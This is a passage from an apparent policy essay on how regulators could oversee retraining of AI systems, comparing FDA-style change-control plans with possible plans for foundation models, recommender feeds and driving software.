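Approving retraining in advance works only if the developer keeps the old version available. A better plan would tie the product to one version of the foundation model and let the company switch only after the new version passes secret tests.

A developer could still use a limited plan for the foundation model itself. The developer might promise that small updates between major releases will not lower the model's refusal rate for dangerous requests by more than two percentage points, measured on questions held by a government tester. An update that gave the model an important new ability would need a full evaluation, just as the patient monitor needs a new submission when it learns to predict. Major new models would fall outside such a plan, because developers train them largely to add new abilities.

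Recommenders have a clearer task, but they can't be tested against right answers the way a lung scanner can be tested against records of who had the disease. No record shows which video a teenager should have seen next, so a plan would have to limit what the feed shows. For example, the platform could run scripted test accounts after every retraining and restore the previous version if the share of videos about sadness exceeded a fixed limit.

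Nightly tests with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Reducing that to one every 20 years would require roughly three times as many test recommendations for the same chance of detecting a real problem. Automated accounts can easily provide these. But like other simulated users, they can't show effects on habits or sleep, so the platform would still need data from real people.

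The FDA can attach a retraining plan to an authorisation and refuse the authorisation if the plan is poor. But foundation models and recommenders don't legally need this kind of authorisation in the United States or the EU, so a regulator has nothing to attach a plan to. The EU could instead ask for a plan in the reports that developers and large platforms already have to submit. Tesla's driving software would be a more natural place to start, because it has a defined task, repeatable road tests and an authority that can withhold approval.
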